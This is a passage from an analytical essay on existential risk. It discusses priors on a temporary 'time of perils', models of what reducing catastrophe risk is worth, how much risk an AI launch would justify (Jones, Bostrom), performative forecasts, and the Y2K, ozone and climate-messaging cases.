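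Nielsen believes that someone will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would make the discovery come sooner. He doesn't argue for this in detail, and says that would require conveying an entire scientific culture. As a precedent, he cites Admiral William Leahy, an experienced naval officer who had taught physics and chemistry and was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen suspects that many economists dismiss existential risk because they have little feeling for what may still be undiscovered in the physical world, and adds that physicists often have poor intuitions about economics. That could explain why economists produced the model in which people buy their way to safety, while a physicist worries about dangers that no amount of money would remove.

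The danger from new inventions might also end. If there are only so many important technologies to discover, people who survived the discovery of all of them would face no new ones, though they would still have to live with those they had already discovered.

### The dispute over priors

Since nobody can observe the next thousand years, much depends on the prior, the credence a person gives the hypothesis before considering specific arguments. Thorstad thinks it should be extremely low. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, he observes that people can invent endless dramatic stories about the distant future, and gives the example of everyone being tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such stories exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. A story in which risk climbs to 10–20%, falls ten-thousandfold and stays at that lower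 level for a million years is also very specific, and Thorstad sees no reason to start with a credence anywhere near 1%.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell had argued that a 1% credence would be enough to make the stakes very high, because the future in question is so large. Replying to Thorstad's essay, he wrote that he had meant the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and he denied that futures full of carols are remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter thought their real disagreement was over whether the credence should be very low, and was inclined to side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant less than one in 10,000.

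Whoever is right about that, a 1% credence that the danger will fall far enough would not justify the combined view. It might give someone a reason to work on preventing extinction, but a person who expects the long run to be good must think the danger will more likely than not fall that far.

Other defenders of the hypothesis compare it with its rivals. Humanity would hardly have survived for 200,000 years if existential risk had always been high. The view that the risk is low even now contradicts the first premise, which many of the critics' opponents accept on other grounds. The remaining possibilities are that the risk has risen and will stay high, or that it has risen and will fall again. These defenders find a risk that stays high at least as strange as one that falls. They argue that, outside games of chance, it is hard to think of anything that repeatedly faces a one in six risk of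 destruction; a person with a dangerous infection, for example, usually either dies or recovers.

Critics have two good replies. The first is that patients who face a high risk for a long time mostly die, so we rarely meet them. The second is that "it will fall again" covers many futures. The risk could decline slowly, decline only by half, or drop for two centuries and then return with the next weapon. Only a few of these futures satisfy all four of Thorstad's premises.

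Suppose that someone who accepts the first premise gives a 40% chance to a fall in risk within three centuries, a 25% chance that such a fall would be ten-thousandfold, and a 20% chance that a fall that large would last a million years. She then gives the whole sequence a 2% chance. To bring that down to one in 100,000, she would have to give each step only about 2%, which seems too confident for questions about which people know so little. But the full hypothesis is very unlikely even on her original figures.

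The combined view needs only the weaker version, which is more plausible because it requires just a twentyfold fall in risk lasting several thousand years. Neither side can work out how likely such a fall is from the shape of the risk curve alone. A statistician in 1750 with perfect records of every smallpox death could not have predicted that the disease would disappear, because nothing in the records described a vaccine.

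## What the combination implies for preventing disaster and taking risks

People who hold both views have to decide how much effort to put into preventing a catastrophe and how much danger to accept to reach the good future they expect. Their optimism can seem to support both caution and risk-taking. The better the long run is likely to be, the more people would lose by going extinct, and the more they could gain from a gamble that might bring that future about.

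### What prevention is worth

It seems obvious that preventing extinction matters more if extinction is likely. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this is often untrue. He starts from a model of Toby Ord's in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if people survive it, so the first is worth *v* × (1 − *r*) on average, the second *v* × (1 − *r*)², and so on. Together they come to

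value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but cannot affect later risks. If *f* is 10%, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. People who survive get this century and the whole future after it, which are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, or *v* ÷ *r*. Multiplying the two gives

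value of the cut = *f* × *v*.

If the risk is the same every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but survivors have less to look forward to because they face the same danger every century. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth exactly one century.

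A tenth of a century is still a lot, because it means ten years of everyone's life. Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing catastrophe is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. In this model, removing a trillionth of the century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century. For eight billion people, that adds up to about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

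Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. That comparison is worse for the pessimist, because taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

Future centuries may also be better than this one, with more people or happier ones. Thorstad considers cases where the value of the *n*th century grows in proportion to *n*, *n*² or *n*³. Cubic growth might describe people settling planets in every direction at a constant speed. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk in each case, measured in centuries like the present one.

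| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *n* | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| *n*² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| *n*³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth can make prevention enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Exponential growth would be an exception, because if every century were at least 25% better than the last, the future would have infinite value even at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad considers such growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

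Lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century, and lowering it to 2% would be worth just 45 centuries.

A constant high risk of extinction works like a discount rate. At 20% per century, a benefit due in a thousand years keeps about 11% of its value, because there will probably be no one to enjoy it. Someone who fears extinction and doesn't expect the danger to fall has good reason to focus on helping people alive today, even if she thinks future people matter just as much.

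### Prevention when the danger is temporary

The result changes if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level, *q*, for ever. Once people reach safety, their future is worth *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

The first part, the gain during the dangerous centuries, is never more than a fraction *f* of one century. The second part, the gain from being more likely to reach safety, can be much larger.

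For example, suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Survivors have an 80% chance of getting through the next century, and the safe future after that is worth 999 centuries. The gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160 in one sentence of his draft, but his formula and table both give 16.) If the later risk is 1% per century, the same cut is worth only about 1.6 centuries.

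| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the safety that follows. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy a long life and should spend heavily on protection. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she may as well enjoy the time she has.

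Someone who expects a 20% risk of catastrophe in every century should value a 10% cut in this century's risk at a tenth of a century, and so should someone who expects a 0.1% risk in every century. Someone who expects a 20% risk in each of the first two centuries and 0.1% in each century afterwards should value the same cut at 16 centuries. Prevention is therefore worth far more on the combined view than on consistent pessimism or consistent optimism.

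This depends on measuring cuts as fractions of the existing risk, so that the same fraction removes more risk when the danger is larger. A project that instead lowers this century's risk by 0.05 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.1% in every century, about 0.4 of a century if the danger is temporary, and 1/400 of a century if the risk is 20% in every century. Measured this way, present danger adds nothing to the project's value, and only long-run optimism makes that value large.

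### Replies to the argument

A defender of prevention may answer that she doesn't have to be confident that the danger is temporary. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so its expected value is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. Even a 1% credence that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after two centuries would add 160 centuries.

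Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examined the assumptions behind this reply. Adamczewski, Thorstad and Muñoz Morán had earlier modelled what follows if the danger is temporary, but spent little time on whether it is. Rethink Priorities listed 18 premises that may be needed for a popular version of the reply, in which AI is the main danger now and well-designed AI later removes nearly all danger.

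Some of the premises concern the present, including that misaligned AI would be easier to build than safe AI and that nothing else will kill everyone before safe AI arrives. The premises about the future are that safe AI can solve the remaining problems and keep them solved, and that the long future it protects will be good, which it might not be if farmed or wild animals suffer on a vast scale. The number of happy lives in that future must also carry enough moral weight.

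Rethink Priorities declined to put a probability on each premise and warned that some may be unnecessary. The probability that all 18 hold is very sensitive to those numbers. It would be 15% if each premise were 90% likely given the ones before it, but 0.6% if each were 75% likely. Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence in the whole story is reasonable, and concludes that anyone who justifies prevention by this story alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%.

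That criticism applies to people who claim that prevention outweighs every other cause, but someone can hold the combined view without claiming this. She might expect a catastrophe risk of one in six per century for two centuries and a twentieth of that afterwards, which would be enough for optimism about the year 3000. Reducing this century's risk by 10% would then add about 1.7 centuries to humanity's expected future. That is 17 times the gain under a constant risk, but it isn't astronomical.

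The quality of the safe future matters as well as its length. If there were a 60% chance that life in it would be as good as life is now, and a 40% chance that it would be as bad as life now is good, 16 centuries of it would be worth only about 3 centuries of life as it is now. Someone who expects people to survive but live badly has little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of that future.

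She still has the ordinary reason to prevent extinction, which is that it would kill everyone alive. Reducing the chance of imminent extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million living people on average. Thorstad accepts that some prevention may be worth its cost for their sake alone, and has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes.

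### How much risk an optimist should accept

Long-run optimism can also be a reason to accept danger. Let the status quo be worth 1, a successful gamble *G* and a disaster 0. If the risk of disaster is *p*, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* on average. This is more than 1 as long as

*p* < 1 − 1 ÷ *G*.

If success would be twice as good as the status quo, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 50%. The limit rises to 90% if success would be ten times as good, and to 99.9% if it would be a thousand times as good. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 10% must think success would be only about 11% better than the status quo, which is an odd view for a technology optimist.

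The rule becomes more alarming when people can use it repeatedly. Suppose a gamble has a 60% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 40% chance of destroying it. Its average value is 1.2, so the rule favours it. If people take the same gamble ten times, the average value rises to about 6.2, but the chance that anyone survives is 0.6%. The entire average comes from that one unlikely outcome, in which the world is 1,024 times better.

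An optimist can avoid this conclusion if extra wealth adds less and less to people's lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) calculates how much this matters when AI could bring either rapid growth or extinction. As in the growth model discussed earlier, the parameter *γ* sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

Jones starts with a typical American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. If death counts as 0 and her present life counts as 6, then with *γ* at 2 even unlimited consumption could raise the value of her life only to 7. *G* is then at most 7 ÷ 6, so she should refuse any risk of death above 14%. With *γ* at 3, the best possible life counts as 6.5, which lowers the limit to about 8%. With *γ* at 1, the value of her life has no upper limit, so unlimited consumption would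 justify any risk short of certain death.

### Growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, people can use an AI that makes their consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. They should keep using it as long as another year's growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. At first, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth is worth 10%. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten, because the expected loss then also reaches 10%.

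If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% risk.

If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, it costs 12% of a year's consumption from the start, so people should never use the AI, whichever of these values *γ* has. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. With *γ* at 1, the best policy switches from 40 years of use to none somewhere between those two figures, and nobody can currently estimate the danger that precisely.

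In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction and asks how much of it people should accept when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once. AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
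|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%, even if AI made consumption unlimited. That is about half of the 14% in the simpler calculation, because people would become richer even without AI. With *γ* at 1.5, the value in the growth model, Jones's formula gives about 17%. If wealth were the only benefit, a 10% risk, like the one in the 90/10 case, would therefore be acceptable at 1.5 but not at 2.

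Optimists who hope technology will cure diseases have a much stronger reason to risk catastrophe than those who hope it will make people richer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. People who would accept only a 4.9% risk for rapid growth would accept 29% if they could also expect to live twice as long.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only unlimited consumption, giving more weight to later generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in Jones's example with *γ* at 2, since there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the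 population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

These limits assume that people cannot make AI safer by waiting. Jones acknowledges this and says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. According to a correction added in August 2025, the original code missed the best policy in some cases, and in those cases the best policy includes a pause.

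Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. Parfit would certainly have disagreed with the planner, since the surviving 90% could still have descendants for a billion years.

### Waiting for a safer chance

The rule for accepting a gamble assumes that the only alternative is keeping the status quo forever. If an optimist can reach the same good future later with less danger, she should compare the gamble with waiting. Suppose the risk is 10% now and would be 5% in ten years. If waiting had no downside, she would be choosing between 0.90 × *G* and 0.95 × *G*, so she should wait no matter how large *G* is.

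How much harm waiting does depends on whose lives are counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that each year of delay in settling space loses the chance of an enormous number of happy lives, but that utilitarians should still care far more about safety than speed. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If people could flourish for at least a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose at most 1% of that time, while extinction would lose all of it.

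In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. *G* is then 1,400 ÷ 40, or 35, and launching at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

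At a risk of just under 97%, nearly everyone's gain comes from a small chance of an extremely long life. Most people dislike such gambles, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore also tries a formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from research in health economics. If the formula is applied directly to years of life, a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a risk of up to 93% for a chance at 1,400 years. Someone who thought no life could be worth more than three times her present 40 years would accept a risk of at most 67%.

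Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, and let *s* be the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch and *k* the much lower rate after a successful one. If future years count as much as present ones, the best delay, in years, is

(1 ÷ *s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*) ÷ (*m* − *k*)],

or zero if this is negative. For people alive now, *m* is 2.5% a year and *k* is about 0.07%.

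The same formula applies when the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of ever reaching the good future. In that case, *m* is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe while people wait, and *k* is zero if a successful launch ends the danger. The table assumes that *m* is 0.1% a year in this case. In both cases, it assumes that safety work reduces the risk of launching by 10% a year.

| Risk of launching today | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for humanity's whole future |
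|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7 months |
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 10% | None | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 10% and falling by a tenth each year, and still give opposite advice. One counts every death from old age or disease as a harm caused by delay. The other counts only events that could end humanity's future, which are much rarer, so she can justify waiting until the risk of launching is below 1%.

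The size of the disagreement depends partly on a simplifying assumption, a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This rate matches an average of 40 remaining years, but it overstates how many people die early. Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the population a year. At that rate, the best delay for people alive now would be about five years for a 10% risk, rather than zero, though the two answers would still be far apart.

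Discounting future years also makes people alive now more willing to wait, at least if superintelligence lengthens life without improving it. If the risk is 50% and safety never improves, they should launch at once if they don't discount, but never if they discount by 3% a year.

### What a pause could do

The 22-year delay is right only if waiting is fairly safe. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. Faster computers might make progress dangerously abrupt when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

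A permanent ban matters a great deal to someone who cares about the whole future, because it could destroy most of humanity's potential without killing anyone. If every year of pausing brought a 1% chance of such a ban, on top of the 0.1% danger already in the table, the best delay for a 10% risk would shrink from 22 years to about six months. People who want to protect the long run can therefore agree about the risks of AI but disagree about a pause, because they have different opinions about whether governments would ever lift it.

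The timing of a pause matters too. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because they can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, developers reach that point in five years. Safety then improves at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause for people alive now is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

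People alive now differ in how much they stand to gain from speed. An 80-year-old with heart disease will probably die during a long pause, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer technology and still expect to benefit. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

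In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This fairly describes some of the paper's results, since in many cases the best policy is to reach the technology sooner than developers otherwise would. It is less fair to Bostrom's overall position, because he deliberately left out future generations, which had dominated his 2003 argument.

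Leaving out future generations may misrepresent even the people the analysis is meant to serve. Bostrom considers the objection that old people care about their grandchildren, who would benefit from a slower approach. He answers that the young also care about their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns may roughly cancel. But many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and few want it to end as strongly, so little offsets this wish. If they would give up some of their own expected years of life to make humanity's survival more likely, the delays in the table's first column are too short for them.

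The people who decide when to launch advanced AI may care less about the future than the public does. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching against the other dangers people face while they wait. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

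For example, the head of a company might be willing to launch at any risk below 5%. If the risk is 8%, he waits. If researchers then give him a technique that halves it to 4%, he launches immediately, although another fifteen years of work at the pace assumed in the table would have brought it below 1%.

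## Warnings that change what they predict

The company head in that example takes a bigger gamble after hearing that the danger has halved. Frightening news can instead make people more careful. A person may therefore expect a good outcome because enough others fear a bad one, which is roughly why Pichai is hopeful about AI.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that its river has a 40% chance of flooding next spring if nobody raises the banks. She expects the town to do most of that work, so she privately puts the chance at 8%. She can hold both forecasts because only the 8% takes the town's expected response into account. Romer's conditional optimist says what people would have to do for things to go well, whereas the engineer also predicts that they will do it.

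### An announcement that comes true

The town's reaction depends on what she announces. Let

risk = 0.4 × (1 − effort),

where an effort of 1 would remove the danger completely. Suppose the town's effort is twice the risk she announces, up to a maximum of 1.

| Announced risk | Effort | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40% |
| 8% | 0.16 | 34% |
| 22% | 0.44 | 22% |
| 31% | 0.62 | 15% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 8% |
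| 50% or more | 1 | 0% |

If she announces 40%, the risk falls to 8%, and she will probably look like an alarmist in the summer. If she announces 0%, the risk stays at 40%. Announcing the 8% she privately expects would also be wrong, because the town would relax and the risk would be 34%. The only accurate announcement is the *a* for which *a* = 0.4 × (1 − 2*a*), or about 22%.

The accurate announcement leaves the town with almost three times the risk it would face after a warning of 40%. Even if the town paid her for accuracy, she would choose a different announcement. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the announced probability and what happened (1 for a flood, 0 for none). Her expected penalty is about 0.173 if she announces 22%, but only 0.154 if she announces 31%, because the stronger warning makes a flood less likely and the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest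 performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring announcement almost never matches the probability that results from it.

If the town has to renew its effort every year, she might announce the previous year's actual risk. Starting from 40%, her announcements would go 40%, 8%, 34%, 13%, 30%, 16%, and gradually approach 22%. But if the town's effort were three times the announced risk, the town would swing between alarm and complacency, and her announcements would alternate between 40% and 0% forever.

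### The results of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like these make economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority changes what it forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which considered price forecasts. Herbert Simon answered him the same year in a paper on election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. Both papers concluded that a public prediction can change events and still come true.

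*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof that a warning can be accurate even when it changes the risk. We can plot the actual risk against the announced risk. When the announced risk is 0%, the actual risk can't be lower, and when it is 100%, the actual risk can't be higher. If the curve between those points has no jumps, it must meet the line on which the two are equal.

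When the response to a forecast jumps at a threshold, every possible forecast may turn out wrong. Suppose a risk is 40% if the government does nothing, and the government ignores announced risks below 25% but removes any announced at 25% or more. Announcing less than 25% leaves the risk at 40%, and announcing 25% or more reduces it to zero, so no announcement comes true. Real governments often act only once a danger passes some threshold. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics conclude that the 1954 results rarely apply to social life. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

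Finding the right announcement is also harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would have to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the town only half believes the engineer, its effort equals the announced risk instead of twice that. Her announcement of 22% then leaves a risk of 31%. To be right, she would have had to announce 29%.

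An optimist can therefore count on other people's fear without contradicting herself, but she is forecasting their reaction, and the main evidence for that forecast is history.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears of power cuts, failing water supplies and vanished bank records. Archives of IT reports that the research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in the most important systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations.

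Official forecasts were milder and took repairs into account. In March 1999, a special US Senate committee said that Americans should expect "a bump in the road" and that the worst effects would probably be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee also warned that efforts "must be increased to avert serious disruptions", as quoted in Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*.

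American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, and one estimate put worldwide spending at $500 billion. When 2000 came, hundreds of minor faults occurred, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system, but none caused serious disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary.

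Anyone who paid for Y2K repairs could credit them with the quiet that followed, whether or not the repairs were needed. A better test is to look at those who made few repairs. Quiggin (2005) does this in *The Y2K scare* and concludes that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin thinks most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

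The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that the unprepared were protected by software patches others had made. The Senate committee adds that many countries made hurried repairs in the last two months of 1999, copying methods others had already worked out. It also says that multinational companies fixed their own systems wherever they operated. Faults abroad may also have gone unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman saying that many people were too embarrassed to mention their faults.

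These replies are somewhat convincing for standard software, which one company can repair for millions of customers, but much less so for the chips inside lifts and factory machines, which owners supposedly had to check one by one. In late 1998, experts projected that 2–3% of those chips would fail. A year later, after tests, they expected only 0.001% to fail, at least two thousand times fewer. That part of the danger was greatly exaggerated, and repairs don't explain the difference. The warnings probably prevented many faults in payrolls, accounts and other large systems, but Italy's experience makes it unlikely that they prevented a collapse.

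### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, is a much stronger case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required every country to stop producing them for almost all purposes.

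The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has declined since. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the protocol. They let emissions grow by 3% a year, and by 2065 two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone. That result depends on the simulation's chemistry and its assumption about growth, but other evidence supports the chemistry. Scientists had measured severe damage before the ban, so they weren't relying on a forecast alone. Later, violations of the ban provided an accidental test, and the atmosphere changed in line with the theory. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline of one banned gas,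 CFC-11, had slowed by about half after 2012, which suggested that someone was making it again. Other researchers traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China.

The action that followed the warnings therefore explains most of the good outcome. It is less clear how much the first warning achieved by itself. Molina and Rowland had not predicted a hole over Antarctica, and its discovery frightened the public more than any calculation had. Still, governments signed the protocol before scientists had settled what caused the hole. An optimist can take the case as proof that the world sometimes responds in time, but the damage was visible, slow and reversible, and a danger that gives no sign before it kills everyone would not give people the same chance to respond.

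### Treating catastrophe as certain

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that warnings usually fail because people don't believe what they know. They may accept all the evidence for a coming disaster, but it seems impossible to them until it happens. In a 2002 book, translated as *How to Think About Catastrophe*, he argues that describing a disaster as one possibility among many lets people put it out of their minds. He proposes that they treat the disaster as their fixed future, and then act to prevent it.

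One objection is that if people can avert a catastrophe, it was never certain. Dupuy acknowledges the difficulty and discusses the biblical Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and saw the city spared because its people repented. His answer is that, as with the 22% announcement, the future people imagine must be one that could still come about after they react to it. A catastrophe they were sure to prevent would fail that test, so he leaves a small chance that it happens by accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he says worked because an accidental war always remained possible, and so people stayed afraid.

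In the flood model, announcing a 100% risk removes the danger if people believe it. But if the engineer says 100% about every river, the town will learn to discount her warnings. If it treats her 100% as 20%, the risk is 24%, which is higher than if she had honestly said 40% and been believed. Another danger of Dupuy's method is that people who really think they are doomed will see no point in acting.

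Someone who follows Dupuy can expect the long run to go well without contradicting herself, because she treats disaster as certain in order to motivate herself and other people, and her actual estimate of its probability is different. She shouldn't offer that certainty to a forecaster as evidence, and if someone asks how likely the disaster is, she should give her actual estimate.

### Nielsen's paradoxes

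Nielsen thinks the effect of warnings also makes existential risks hard to argue about. One of his three "persuasion paradoxes" is that any strong enough argument for such a risk will probably lead people to avert it. The other two concern superintelligent AI. If a person can describe in detail how it might destroy humanity, finding that route didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description may miss the real danger. And people who can think of a convincing route are wisely reluctant to publish it. The same problem arises with a recipe for ruin, since the most persuasive argument that one exists would be the recipe itself.

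If Nielsen is right, the lack of a detailed, convincing argument is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary danger. But it isn't evidence of danger either, since imaginary risks also lack convincing arguments. He agrees that asking for more than intuition is reasonable, and recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt specific claims about which materials could sustain a nuclear reaction.

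An optimist can take some comfort from the first paradox, which suggests that the best-supported fears are the least likely to come true. But this assumes that the people convinced by the argument are able and willing to act. A tenant who learns that her building is unsafe can't rebuild it, and her landlord, if he learns of it too, may prefer to sell.

### Whether gloomy messages make people act

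In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a gloomy warning, one of ten other messages or exercises, or a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight per person.

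"Doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest effect of any message on any of the four measures. But people who read them planted fewer trees than the control group, and the messages seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. No message increased tree planting. The largest gains in belief and policy support were only 2.3%, from making climate change feel closer, and 2.6%, from writing a letter to a member of a future generation.

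The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to read or complete, so participants may have run out of patience rather than been discouraged by fear. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other messages increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The study also tested only a few minutes of online exposure, and most participants already believed in climate change, with an average belief of about 86 out of 100. A first warning about an unfamiliar danger might have a larger effect.

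Even so, the results count against the assumption that doubling alarm doubles effort. People seem to share gloomy warnings widely, and an optimist who sees them everywhere could easily mistake sharing for work on the problem. In the ozone case, however, a few governments and chemical companies did most of the work. A warning that has little effect on the average reader may still succeed if it reaches the people who write the rules.

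### Relying on other people's fear

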